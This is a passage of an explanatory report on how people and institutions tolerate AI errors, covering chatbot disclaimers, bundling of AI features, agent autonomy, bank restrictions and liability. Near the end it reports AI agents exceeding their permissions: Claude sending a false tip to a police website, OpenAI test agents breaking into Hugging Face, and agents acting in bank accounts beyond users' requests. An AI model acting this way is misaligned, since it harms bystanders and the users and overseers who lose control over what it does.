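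In all these cases, the company had warned someone other than the person who complained. A warning lets readers check an answer before acting on it, but a publisher whose customers read that it is a fraud gets no such chance. A warning protects the publisher only if readers heed it, so the fairest reason to let a warning defeat a defamation claim is that it stopped readers from believing the statement. Riehl's experience suggests that warnings sometimes can.

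### When the user loses money

Jake Moffatt lost money after relying on an answer from Air Canada's chatbot. Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and according to the chatbot, passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36. The airline then refused a partial refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The correct policy was on a page linked from the chatbot's answer.

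In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held that the airline had negligently misled its customer, Moffatt. The tribunal called Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its chatbot "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

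This case did not test the effect of a warning, although people often cite it as proof that companies can't disclaim their chatbots' mistakes. Air Canada produced no evidence of a notice about accuracy, and it relied on contract terms without showing them to the tribunal. It also did not explain what kind of chatbot it used, so the mistake may not have been a hallucination. An airline with a clear notice beside the chat window could argue that relying on the chatbot was unreasonable. The tribunal's objection to expecting customers to double-check information would still count against that argument, especially when the question is about the airline's own prices.

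Companies sometimes pay without a ruling. ConsumerAffairs' *To err is human, also chatbotful* describes a Utah homeowner whose warranty company's chatbot promised him $3,000 for a new air conditioner. The company admitted the mistake but denied legal responsibility. It paid after a television station contacted the state's consumer protection agency, which took up the case.

These customers had a stronger position than someone who asks a general chatbot about airline fares. An airline knows its own refund policy and can have its chatbot quote it word for word, whereas OpenAI can't check every airline's policy. A warning is more reasonable when the company giving it has no better access to the answer than the user does.

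Warnings should matter less when someone gets hurt, since even the American exception for unavoidably unsafe products requires sellers to do more than warn.

### Do warnings make people more careful?

A warning that is the same under every answer does not help users choose the ones most likely to be wrong and check those. At the error rate Oumi measured for AI Overviews, 91 of every 100 answers with the warning would be correct, so users would have good reason to stop reading it. Most ChatGPT users do not seem to check sources regularly, though nobody knows what they would do without a notice.

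In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to set up a computer securely with the help of a chatbot. After three tasks with good advice, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants were better at spotting bad advice on subjects they knew something about.

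The study was small, participants could not search the web, and the researchers did not compare people who saw a warning with people who did not. Still, it suggests that general warnings have limits. Telling someone to check a chatbot's advice on firewalls helps little if she doesn't know enough about firewalls to recognise a mistake and has nowhere else to look.

Stating a model's accuracy may be more useful than a general warning, at least at first. Lit and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Yin and others in which a model's stated accuracy affected how much people trusted it. The effect was much smaller once people had seen how accurate the model was in practice. Relying on experience makes sense if people can see the model's mistakes. Chatbot users often can't, so they may come to think a product is more accurate than it is.

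A warning about a particular answer should also be more informative than a permanent notice, but such warnings have become rarer in medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked successive language models 500 medical questions and checked the answers for a statement that they were not professional medical advice. The share with such a statement fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to under 1% for 2025 models. The newer models were more accurate, so users needed the statement less often. But a user may reasonably take the lack of a warning in an answer about her medicine as a sign of confidence.

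### Products sold with an error rate

Some products that are often wrong come with figures for how often. US rules require the leaflet for a diagnostic test to describe its performance, including its accuracy where appropriate. Suppose that, according to its leaflet, a home infection test detects 80% of infections and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. If 2,000 people take the test and 100 are infected, it will find 80 infections, miss 20 and give 19 false alarms. A positive result is then right 81% of the time and a negative one 99%. A buyer can compare these figures with a rival test's, and someone with symptoms and a negative result can use them to decide whether to take another test.

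Weather forecasters go further and attach a probability to each prediction. If it rains on about 30% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, her forecasts are well calibrated, even though it stays dry on most of those days. The probability lets people make decisions that they could not make from a notice that forecasts can be wrong. For example, someone who would have to pay $10 for dry-cleaning if he got wet, and would pay $2 to avoid carrying an umbrella, should carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 20%.

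AI notices usually give no failure rate, so they don't help anyone choose between products. Models differed widely in the June 2026 test of voting questions, but "can make mistakes" is equally true of all of them. Users need the failure rate to decide how much checking is worthwhile, and with only the notice they have to guess it.

Companies have a legal reason to be vague about accuracy, because customers could hold them to any figure they advertised. A better reason is that no single figure would suit every kind of question.

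Makers of diagnostic tests have a similar problem, since the share of positive results that are right depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. They deal with it by reporting separate error rates for people with and without the disease. An AI company could also publish separate error rates for different kinds of question, such as medicine doses and voting deadlines, and the share of each kind that its model declined to answer.

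## Does bundling AI into other products shield its errors?

Bundling AI into other products probably protects companies from losing customers over its errors, but it has not protected them from embarrassment. A shop loses a sale when a customer returns an unreliable kettle, whereas someone who dislikes the AI summaries in a search engine has nothing to return, because the company offers the search engine as a whole.

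AI is bundled in two ways. Some companies add AI features, such as AI Overviews in Google Search, to products people already use, so nobody chooses or pays for the features separately. Others sell subscriptions, such as ChatGPT's, which people do choose, but one fee covers hundreds of different tasks, so successes at some can make up for failures at others.

### Why companies sell things together

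Economists have studied why bundling is profitable more than how it affects quality. *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (Adams and Yellen, 1976) compares selling two goods separately, selling them only as a package (pure bundling), and offering both options (mixed bundling). The table gives a similar, invented example, showing the most that each of two customers would pay per year.

| Customer | Office programs | AI assistant | Both |
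|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| Student | $50 | $60 | $110 |

If the company sells the goods separately, it can make at most $100 from the programs and $60 from the assistant. If it sells only the package, each customer will pay $110, so it makes $220 instead of $160. The lawyer now pays for an assistant that she would not have bought for $60, and the company can report two AI customers instead of one.

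Errors still cost the company money in this example. If the assistant became less reliable and each customer valued it at $10 less, the company would have to cut the package price to $100 to keep both customers, losing $20 in total. It would have lost only $10 if it sold the assistant separately, because only the student was paying for it. Bundling shields errors when customers value the rest of the package at more than the full price. At a package price of $80, the lawyer would keep paying even if the assistant were useless. Many real customers are probably in her position, since a company can rarely charge each customer the most they would pay.

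*Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) extends the theory to packages of hundreds or thousands of digital goods. People disagree a lot about the value of any one good, but much less about the value of a large collection, because their likes and dislikes average out. Suppose each of 100 goods is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $1 to a customer, independently of the other goods. Sold separately, the goods would bring in at most $25 per customer, at 50 cents each. But about 96% of customers would value the collection at more than $45, so selling it at that price would bring in about $43 per customer.

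The result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. One is "free disposal", meaning that customers can ignore whatever they don't want, so adding a good never makes the package worth less. Bakos and Brynjolfsson note that goods some people dislike, such as advertisements, can wipe out the gains from bundling. A wrong summary that a reader can't avoid may do the same.

The other assumption is that an extra copy costs nothing, but every AI answer uses computing power. In one of their examples, only 1% of customers have any use for each good, and bundling stops being profitable once supplying a good costs about 0.4% of the most anyone would pay for it. A company therefore has reason not to run an expensive AI feature for everyone if few people want it, unless it expects another benefit, such as keeping up with rivals.

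Bundling theory is only a rough guide to real markets. In *Does Economics Provide a Reliable Guide to Regulating Commodity Bundling by Firms?*, Kobayashi (2005) found that most of the literature consisted of theoretical models, often of a monopolist, with untested assumptions.

### A subscription used for 100 tasks

Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for a chatbot and gives it 100 tasks. It fails 20 of them, mostly when reading crumpled receipts. Each success saves her $1 worth of time. Checking costs her 10 cents a task and catches half of the failures, and each failure she misses costs her $2.

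| Tasks | Number | Failures | Value of successes | Cost of checking | Cost of missed failures | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and summaries | 80 | 4 | $76 | $8 | $4 | $64 |
| Receipts | 20 | 16 | $4 | $2 | $16 | −$14 |
| All | 100 | 20 | $80 | $10 | $20 | $50 |

After the fee she is $30 better off, so she should keep the subscription even though the chatbot fails one time in five. If a company put the same software in a device that only read receipts, she would return it, because it would not be worth using even for free.

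If she stopped giving the chatbot receipts, her gain would rise to $44 a month and the failure rate she experienced would fall to 5%. A tester who gave the chatbot all 100 tasks would still measure a 20% failure rate, and might conclude that its subscribers tolerate far more failure than they do.

Averaging across tasks can't be the whole explanation. A kettle that failed to boil one time in five would also be more useful than no kettle, but its owner would still return it because the shop sells a working one for the same price. The subscriber can't exchange her chatbot for one that never makes mistakes.

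### Google's and Apple's summaries

Google began showing AI Overviews to all American users in May 2024. Users could not turn them off, although they could click a "Web" filter after searching to see only links. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of Overviews that recommended putting glue on pizza to hold the cheese in place and eating at least one small rock a day. Google responded by using less material from satirical sites and forums and showing Overviews for fewer kinds of search, but it did not let users turn them off.

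Ridicule seems to have prompted these changes, since users had no subscription to cancel. They could have switched to another search engine, but that would have meant giving up the rest of Google Search to avoid one part of it.

Apple's customers had more freedom to refuse. In late 2024, iPhone owners had to turn on Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, to get summaries of their notifications, and they could turn the summaries off for any app. News publishers could not opt out of having their notifications summarised. In December 2024, a summary of BBC notifications falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained about the false headline, which had appeared under its name.

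Apple first promised to make it clearer when AI had written a summary. In January 2025, after more false headlines, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. It brought them back later that year as an option with a warning. Few people would have returned an iPhone over a bad headline, so publishers' complaints probably mattered more to Apple than lost sales.

### Copilot in Microsoft 365

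Microsoft charged for Copilot, the AI assistant it added on 31 October 2024 to the Australian home versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. The Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's consumer regulator, sued Microsoft in October 2025. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, the company told about 2.7 million subscribers that they could either accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. Subscribers could also switch to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but they could find it only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. Economists would call Microsoft's offer mixed bundling, but if the ACCC is right, Microsoft described it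 to customers as pure bundling.

The difference affects what we can infer from sales. Someone who needs Word and doesn't know about the Classic plan will pay A$159 even if she thinks Copilot is useless. The ACCC says the office programs are essential to many people and have few substitutes. Someone who knows about both plans and still pays the extra A$50 presumably thinks Copilot is worth having despite its errors, or wants the other new features that the Classic plan may not get. From January 2025, subscribers could also switch Copilot off, but that did not lower their bill.

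Microsoft apologised and offered refunds ten days after the ACCC sued, according to InDaily's *Microsoft apologises, offers refunds to nearly 3 million Aussies* (2025). "In hindsight, we could have been clearer," the company said in a statement quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. In its refund email, Microsoft promised to refund the difference in price to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan by the end of 2025.

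Microsoft is still fighting the case, and the court had not ruled by July 2026. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, summarises Microsoft's defence. The company argues that subscribers expect software to keep changing, and that the Classic plan was a "retention offer" for people about to leave, which it did not have to advertise to everyone. Maddocks thinks Microsoft will struggle with these arguments because the emails appeared to set out all of a subscriber's choices.

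Two European regulators have since opened investigations. The Italian Competition Authority said in June 2026 that Microsoft appeared to have moved customers to the more expensive plan by default. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed in July, and its *Microsoft* (2026) says the CMA has made no finding. All three regulators are concerned with what Microsoft told customers about the plans, and none alleges that Copilot makes too many mistakes. If the regulators succeed, customers will find it easier to refuse an unreliable assistant, but Microsoft won't have to make it more reliable.

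### AI sold on its own

The Humane AI Pin was an AI product that customers could return. The small device clipped onto clothing and answered spoken questions. Humane, a start-up, launched it in April 2024 for $699, and reviewers complained of wrong answers, slow responses and overheating.

Gruber (2024) quotes a report by The Verge, based on internal sales data, that customers returned more Humane AI Pins than they bought between May and August. The reported totals differ somewhat. Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins faster than the company can sell* gives about 3,000 returns out of 10,000 sales, or 30%. Silicon Republic's *The Humane AI Pin is facing a wave of product returns* (2024) gives returns worth more than $1 million against lifetime sales of more than $9 million, which suggests a lower rate. Either rate would be a serious problem for a start-up, particularly since Humane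 could not refurbish and resell returned pins. The company cut the price by $200 in October 2024. In February 2025 it agreed to sell most of its assets to HP, and the pins stopped working at the end of the month.

The pin is weak evidence about tolerance for AI errors, because many owners may have returned it over its heat or its price. It also bundled many tasks, and it failed despite doing some of them successfully. Most owners already had a phone that did the same tasks better.

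OpenAI sells ChatGPT on its own, and the best-known paid version costs $20 a month. Subscribers can cancel at any time, but many keep paying despite its errors. Bundling with older products can't explain why they stay, though the range of tasks that one fee covers may partly explain it.

### When bundling makes people less tolerant

Bundling can also make people less patient with errors. It brings AI to people who never asked for it, and people generally accept less risk when they haven't chosen it. It also reaches people who rarely follow AI, and such people seemed less forgiving of failures on easy diagrams in the bidding experiment. Unwilling users of a bundled feature may therefore judge its errors more harshly than subscribers judge a chatbot's.

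AI errors can also damage a large company's reputation. In the restaurant experiment, a chatbot's failed booking made participants want to avoid the whole brand. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023 after an advertisement for Bard, its new chatbot, included a false claim about a space telescope. Investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft's announcement of an AI search engine the day before.

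These pressures work best against errors that make a good story, such as a recommendation to put glue on pizza. Most wrong answers in Overviews are probably duller, such as a museum's opening date that is off by a year. Companies therefore have a strong reason to fix a few ridiculous errors quickly, but less reason to reduce the overall failure rate. Bundling seems to shield ordinary errors quite well, though it makes conspicuous ones more embarrassing.

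### Separating bundling from a zero price

People may put up with AI Overviews simply because they are free. To tell whether bundling has its own effect, we need to compare products that differ in either price or bundling, but not both.

| | No extra charge | Extra charge |
|---|---|---|
| AI on its own | Free version of ChatGPT | Paid version of ChatGPT |
| AI inside another product | Google's AI Overviews | Copilot in Microsoft 365 |

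Comparing these four products would not settle the question, because they do different jobs and make different errors. A better test would randomly assign people to get the same assistant in one of the four ways and vary how often it failed. If a zero price makes people tolerant, additional errors should drive away fewer users of the free versions than of the paid ones. If bundling makes people tolerant, additional errors should drive away fewer users of the bundled versions than of the standalone ones.

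Microsoft may already have much of the evidence. Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* explains that existing British subscribers got Copilot at no extra cost until their subscriptions came up for renewal, then moved to a more expensive plan by default. Because renewal dates fall throughout the year, some subscribers were paying extra for Copilot while others had the same bundle at no extra cost. Microsoft could check whether errors led more of the paying group to stop using Copilot or cancel their subscriptions. The test would work only for subscribers who had noticed the price rise.

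Subscribers learned from the Australian refund email that they could drop Copilot and save money, while the price of the package stayed the same. If those who had encountered the most Copilot errors were no more likely than others to cancel before the email, but much more likely to switch to the Classic plan after it, then bundling had been shielding Copilot's errors.

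## Does tolerance fall when AI acts instead of answering?

Most of the caution about AI agents seems to reflect the larger losses they can cause, not a lower tolerance for failure. Several large American banks have blocked agents from their customers' accounts, and some hold customers responsible for whatever an agent does there. Insurers and public bodies have also become wary of agents. But more people are using agents, and programmers let an agent take more actions without their approval as they gain experience with it.

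### Why an action costs more than an answer

A wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it. If a chatbot recommends the wrong printer cartridge, the shopper can notice before she pays. An agent that orders the wrong cartridge spends her money, and she may not find out until the parcel arrives. She can probably return a cartridge, but she can't take back an email the agent has sent or recover a deleted file that had no backup. The email may also harm its recipient, who never chose to use an agent.

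The rule for when a product is worth using shows how much this matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent saves a woman $5 worth of time per order and costs her 10 cents. Checking and approving each order before the agent pays takes $1 of her time and catches nine mistakes in ten. If the agent pays on its own, she saves that dollar but catches no mistakes before the payment.

| Cost of a wrong order | Highest failure rate worth accepting if she approves each order | Highest failure rate worth accepting if the agent pays on its own |
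|---|---|---|
| $30 | 49% of orders | 14% of orders |
| $600, such as a non-refundable flight | 6% of orders | 0.8% of orders |

Her attitude to errors is the same throughout the table, but the limit falls from about one order in two to less than one in 100.

By the same figures, if a mistake costs $30, she should stop checking orders once fewer than about 3.7% are wrong. If a mistake costs $600, the threshold is about 0.2%. So someone who stops checking an agent may have learned that it is reliable without becoming more willing to accept mistakes.

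### How errors add up

Agents also take many steps in a row, and one bad step can ruin the task. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, an agent will complete about 60% of its 50-step tasks (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it will complete about 95%.

| Success rate per step | 10-step tasks completed | 50-step tasks completed | 200-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
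| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

Someone who accepts one wrong answer in 100 from a chatbot might also accept one failed task in 100 from an agent. If each task has 50 steps that must all succeed, the agent can fail at only about one step in 5,000. That is a failure rate per step 50 times lower than the rate accepted for the chatbot's answers, even though the person tolerates the same share of failed tasks as wrong answers.

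Real agents do better than this formula predicts when they notice their mistakes and repair them. An agent that fails at 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those failures leaves 0.1% of steps wrong, so it too will complete about 95% of 50-step tasks. Repair works well for computer code, which an agent can test and rewrite, but it doesn't help when the agent has paid the wrong person.

### What users let agents do

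Many people are willing to try agents. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails and book travel. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, CNA reported. OpenAI also launched a rival in September, Dots, which can send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. Dots was initially for customers on OpenAI's more expensive plans, and opened to people paying $20 a month on 2 December, Fortune reported that month.

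These figures are better evidence of interest in agents than of trust in them, since someone can set up an account and use it only to summarise their inbox.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best evidence of how people supervise agents. It examined use of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can let it run without asking. People who had used it fewer than 50 times did this in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

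Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one instruction and the next) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving every action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it went wrong.

Users let the agent run freely more often, perhaps because it made fewer mistakes, so the increase does not show that they came to accept more errors. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users who found the agent annoying may also have quit before their 750th session, leaving more patient users in the data.

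Programming is also an unusually forgiving place to use an agent. In a wider sample of almost a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's developer interface, nearly half were software engineering. Of all the actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. These judgements are rough because Claude made them and often lacked information about what happened to its work afterwards.

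If the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible were spread evenly, about a third of 50-step tasks would include at least one. An agent that asked for approval only before those actions would interrupt its user much less than one that asked before every action, and the user could still stop mistakes that can't be undone.

People seem more cautious when an agent can spend their money. A report by the consultancy Bain, quoted by CardRates, found that most shoppers were not yet comfortable letting AI handle a whole transaction. The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks agents that try to log in as its customers, and its chief executive, Rick Wurster, gets a daily count of them. He said the number was small because people weren't using agents "in that way in their financial life", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Schwab can count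 only the agents it detects, so the real number may be higher.

Some companies let an agent prepare a transaction but leave the decision to the customer. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital let its customers use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to analyse their investments and place trades. Customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not withdraw money or make payments (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). This arrangement probably appeals to customers, given the earlier finding that people are more willing to use a model's predictions when they can adjust them.

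### Why banks are blocking agents

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, announced on 13 October 2026 that it was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that letting in just any agent was too risky for clients and the bank. According to 凤凰网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), he also warned that customers who give an outside agent access must take responsibility for that decision.

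Citi does not let outside AI agents log in or carry out transactions, and Morgan Stanley has blocked them from its platforms. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America will limit agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorise. The bank also wants a human to approve any money leaving an account.

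Most of these firms object to agents acting on accounts, not to agents reading them. Citi lets customers share read-only information with some outside services, and JPMorgan supports data sharing that customers have authorised. Schwab plans a controlled connection that would let outside AI models look up balances and investment research but not transfer money. A customer can check a misread balance against her statement, but if an agent sends her money to a stranger, she and the bank may end up arguing over who should repay it.

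The banks have published little evidence about how often agents go wrong. In October, Axios reported that some agents had tried to do things in bank accounts that their users had apparently not asked for. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A person familiar with Morgan Stanley told Dunya News that the bank had not seen any such case. Banks also worry about agents that do what their users intend. Hong cites a research note about criminals who allegedly used three agents to break into at least 27 organisations and steal more than 600,000 credit card records.

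Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. American current accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while some online banks and investment platforms pay between 3.3% and 5%. An agent that moved $10,000 to one of them would raise a customer's yearly interest from about $10 to between $330 and $500, and the customer's old bank would lose cheap money to lend. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that agents could cause a rush of such withdrawals. Charlie Scharf, the head of Wells Fargo, called the worry greatly exaggerated because savers can already move their money online.

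Banks' blocks on AI agents are poor evidence of the failure rate that banks would accept. A bank that wanted to keep its deposits would have reason to block even an agent that never made a mistake. Banks also objected to shared passwords long before AI agents, when budgeting apps logged in as the customer.

Banks may be more willing to accept errors from software they control. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that large American banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

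### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms have treated instructions from a customer's AI agent as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). The terms cover about 70 million digital banking customers, who use agents at their own risk under a clause written in capital letters.

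American law already does much of this without special terms. Regulation E, the federal rule on debit cards and electronic transfers, limits what a customer loses when someone moves her money without authority. But if she gave that person access to the account, the transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop them. The official commentary applies this even when a relative or colleague exceeds the limits she set. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, says this rule is why sharing a password can make the customer liable.

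Suppose a woman gives an agent her debit card details and asks it to buy a shirt for up to $30. It buys one for $300. She will probably have to pay for the agent's mistake, just as she would have had to if her nephew had done that with her card. If a thief had spent the $300 and she had told the bank within two business days of finding out, she would have lost at most $50.

The comparison with a nephew is imperfect because Regulation E refers to a "person" and an agent isn't one. She could ask a nephew to repay her, but PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that US law cannot hold the agent itself responsible. She could try to recover the money from the company that runs the agent, but its terms probably limit how much she can get back. The EU's new product liability directive would not help a European in her position either, since it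 does not cover lost money.

Credit cards offer a little more protection. A separate federal rule lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The table shows how the two sets of rules would probably apply.

| What went wrong | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used stolen details | Customer loses at most $50 if she reports it in time | Customer loses at most $50 |
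| The agent ignored her instructions | Customer probably pays | Customer probably pays |
| The seller sent something other than what the agent ordered | Customer relies on the seller or the card company's own policy | Customer can dispute the charge |

For most small mistakes, the shop's returns policy will matter more than any of these rules, because it usually applies whoever placed the order. An AI ordering the wrong shirt is therefore a quality failure much like a kettle that doesn't boil, but a returns policy doesn't help when the AI transfers money to the wrong account.

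Citi's terms seem to go further than the law allows. According to the Korean report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), they make customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent. But the customer didn't give the hacker access, and the federal law behind Regulation E forbids banks from making consumers waive its protections. A customer who challenged the clause would have a good chance of winning.

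PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York argued that when AI software exceeds its instructions, the provider should bear the loss rather than the customer. This would put the loss on the company best placed to reduce the failure rate.

### What the payment records can prove

Before anyone can decide who bears the loss, they have to establish what the customer told the agent to do. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an essay by Aashis Luitel, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from her account, the payment service's show a charge, and the AI company's show her instruction. All of them may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the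 instruction.

Permission to use an account often lasts much longer than a single task. The user may have approved the agent's access to the shop weeks earlier. That approval is still valid, so the shop accepts the agent's order and can't tell that this time she asked the agent only to look.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to produce better evidence. When the customer is present, she signs a digital record of the exact basket and price before the agent pays. When she is away, she signs her conditions in advance, such as the kind of item and the most she will spend. The shop and the payment service can check the signature and see whether anyone has changed the record.

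These records can show that an agent spent $300 under a $30 limit, but they do not determine whether the customer, the shop, the bank or the AI company should pay the other $270. They are also reliable only if the agent translates the customer's request accurately. If it records "find a shirt" as permission to buy one, and she signs without reading carefully, the records will show that she approved the purchase. Luitel argues that she should see and approve the limits before the agent starts, but reading them takes some of the time she hoped to save on checking. A Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would require many agents to keep records of what they do, but it would not expressly require those records to be linked across companies.

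Some instructions are so vague that no record can show whether the agent followed them. Tearsheet gives the example of a user who asks for a quiet hotel room under $250 and gets one beside a busy street. A computer can check the price, but the request doesn't define "quiet", so the user and the company could disagree about whether the agent failed.

### American Express offers to pay

In April 2026 American Express announced that it would cover its cardholders for mistakes made by AI agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* requires that the agent be registered with the company, that the customer have authorised the purchase, and that the agent have sent American Express a verified record of what the customer wanted. The company described the cover as a future benefit. By November Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* was calling American Express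 the only card provider to offer such protection.

American Express expects to profit from this. Luke Gebb, one of its executives, told Fortune (2026) that agents will improve and that customers who feel confident using them will make more purchases on its network. The company already has staff and procedures for handling disputes.

As a rough calculation, suppose American Express earns 2% of each purchase, and the guarantee brings in purchases that people would not otherwise have made with its cards. If it refunds the full price of every mistake, it will lose money once more than 2% of those purchases are wrong. If it recovers half the cost by returning goods, the limit rises to 4%. Both limits are well below the rates at which chatbots answered factual questions wrongly in the tests since mid-2025.

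The guarantee would instead make the customer much more tolerant. The woman in the first table could accept an agent that got 14% of her $30 orders wrong. If American Express repaid every loss and claiming took no effort, her limit would rise to 98%, because she would lose only her 10 cents whenever the agent failed. American Express would have to be strict because it would cover the losses, even though neither of them had changed their view of AI. It therefore makes sense for the company to admit only registered agents.

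### Insurers and the fear of simultaneous losses

Some insurers, whose business is pricing the risk of failure, are reluctant to cover AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims connected with AI. AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general business liability policies.

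An insurer can cope with a high failure rate if it knows the rate and the failures are independent. Suppose it insures 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000 because of an AI agent. It should expect about 100 claims a year, costing $10 million, and will hardly ever see more than 130. Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, which fails for all of them at once in one year out of 100. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but in a year when the model fails, the insurer owes $1 billion.

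An executive at the insurance broker Aon also told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. The exclusions thus reflect both a low opinion of AI's average performance and the risk of many simultaneous losses, which ordinary software shares, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

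Other insurers sell standalone cover for AI, including Munich Re, which has done so since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. In one of Armilla's examples, a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy treats five errors in every 100 answers as normal and covers only the deterioration, which makes it one of the few contracts that set an acceptable failure rate for AI.

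### When agents affect people who never used them

Public bodies have reacted most strongly to agents that acted on outside systems without permission. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, during tests and internal use. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

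One false tip probably caused the police little trouble, and members of the public presumably send them many. The police's complaint about the delay resembles the reaction to Cruise, which lost officials' trust partly because they thought it had withheld part of a crash video. Police can ignore a bad tip more easily if they know a machine sent it.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a much more serious incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for computer security skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on this.

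We can't infer much about consumers' tolerance from either incident, because both agents were working for the companies that made them. But the incidents show why officials may be stricter with actions than with answers. Chatbot users get some benefit in return for putting up with errors, and they have accepted terms that limit what they can claim. Hugging Face got no benefit from OpenAI's test and had not agreed to bear its risks. Bystanders have objected to self-driving cars for similar reasons.

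### Less tolerance, or larger losses?

Little of the evidence shows that people tolerate errors less when AI acts instead of answering. If they did, they would reject mistakes by agents that were no more harmful, and no harder to notice or undo, than the wrong answers they accept from chatbots. Programmers give agents more freedom where they can undo most mistakes, and people hesitate when an agent can spend their money. Payment law treats an agent that overspends much as it would treat a relative who overspent the user's money.

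An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could give participants a small budget and an AI shopping tool with a known failure rate. For half of them, the tool would recommend an item, and the order would go through after an hour unless they cancelled it. For the other half, the tool would buy the item immediately, and they would have an hour to cancel for a full refund. Both groups would face the same losses and have the same chance to prevent them. If the second group offered to pay less for the tool, the reason would be that it had acted.

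The number of users also helps explain why institutions worry about agents while individuals sign up for them. Suppose 10 million people each let an agent make one purchase a week, and the agents get one in 1,000 wrong. The average user would have a wrong purchase about once every 19 years, while banks and card companies would have to deal with 10,000 a week.

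## Should AI products meet the same standard as other goods?

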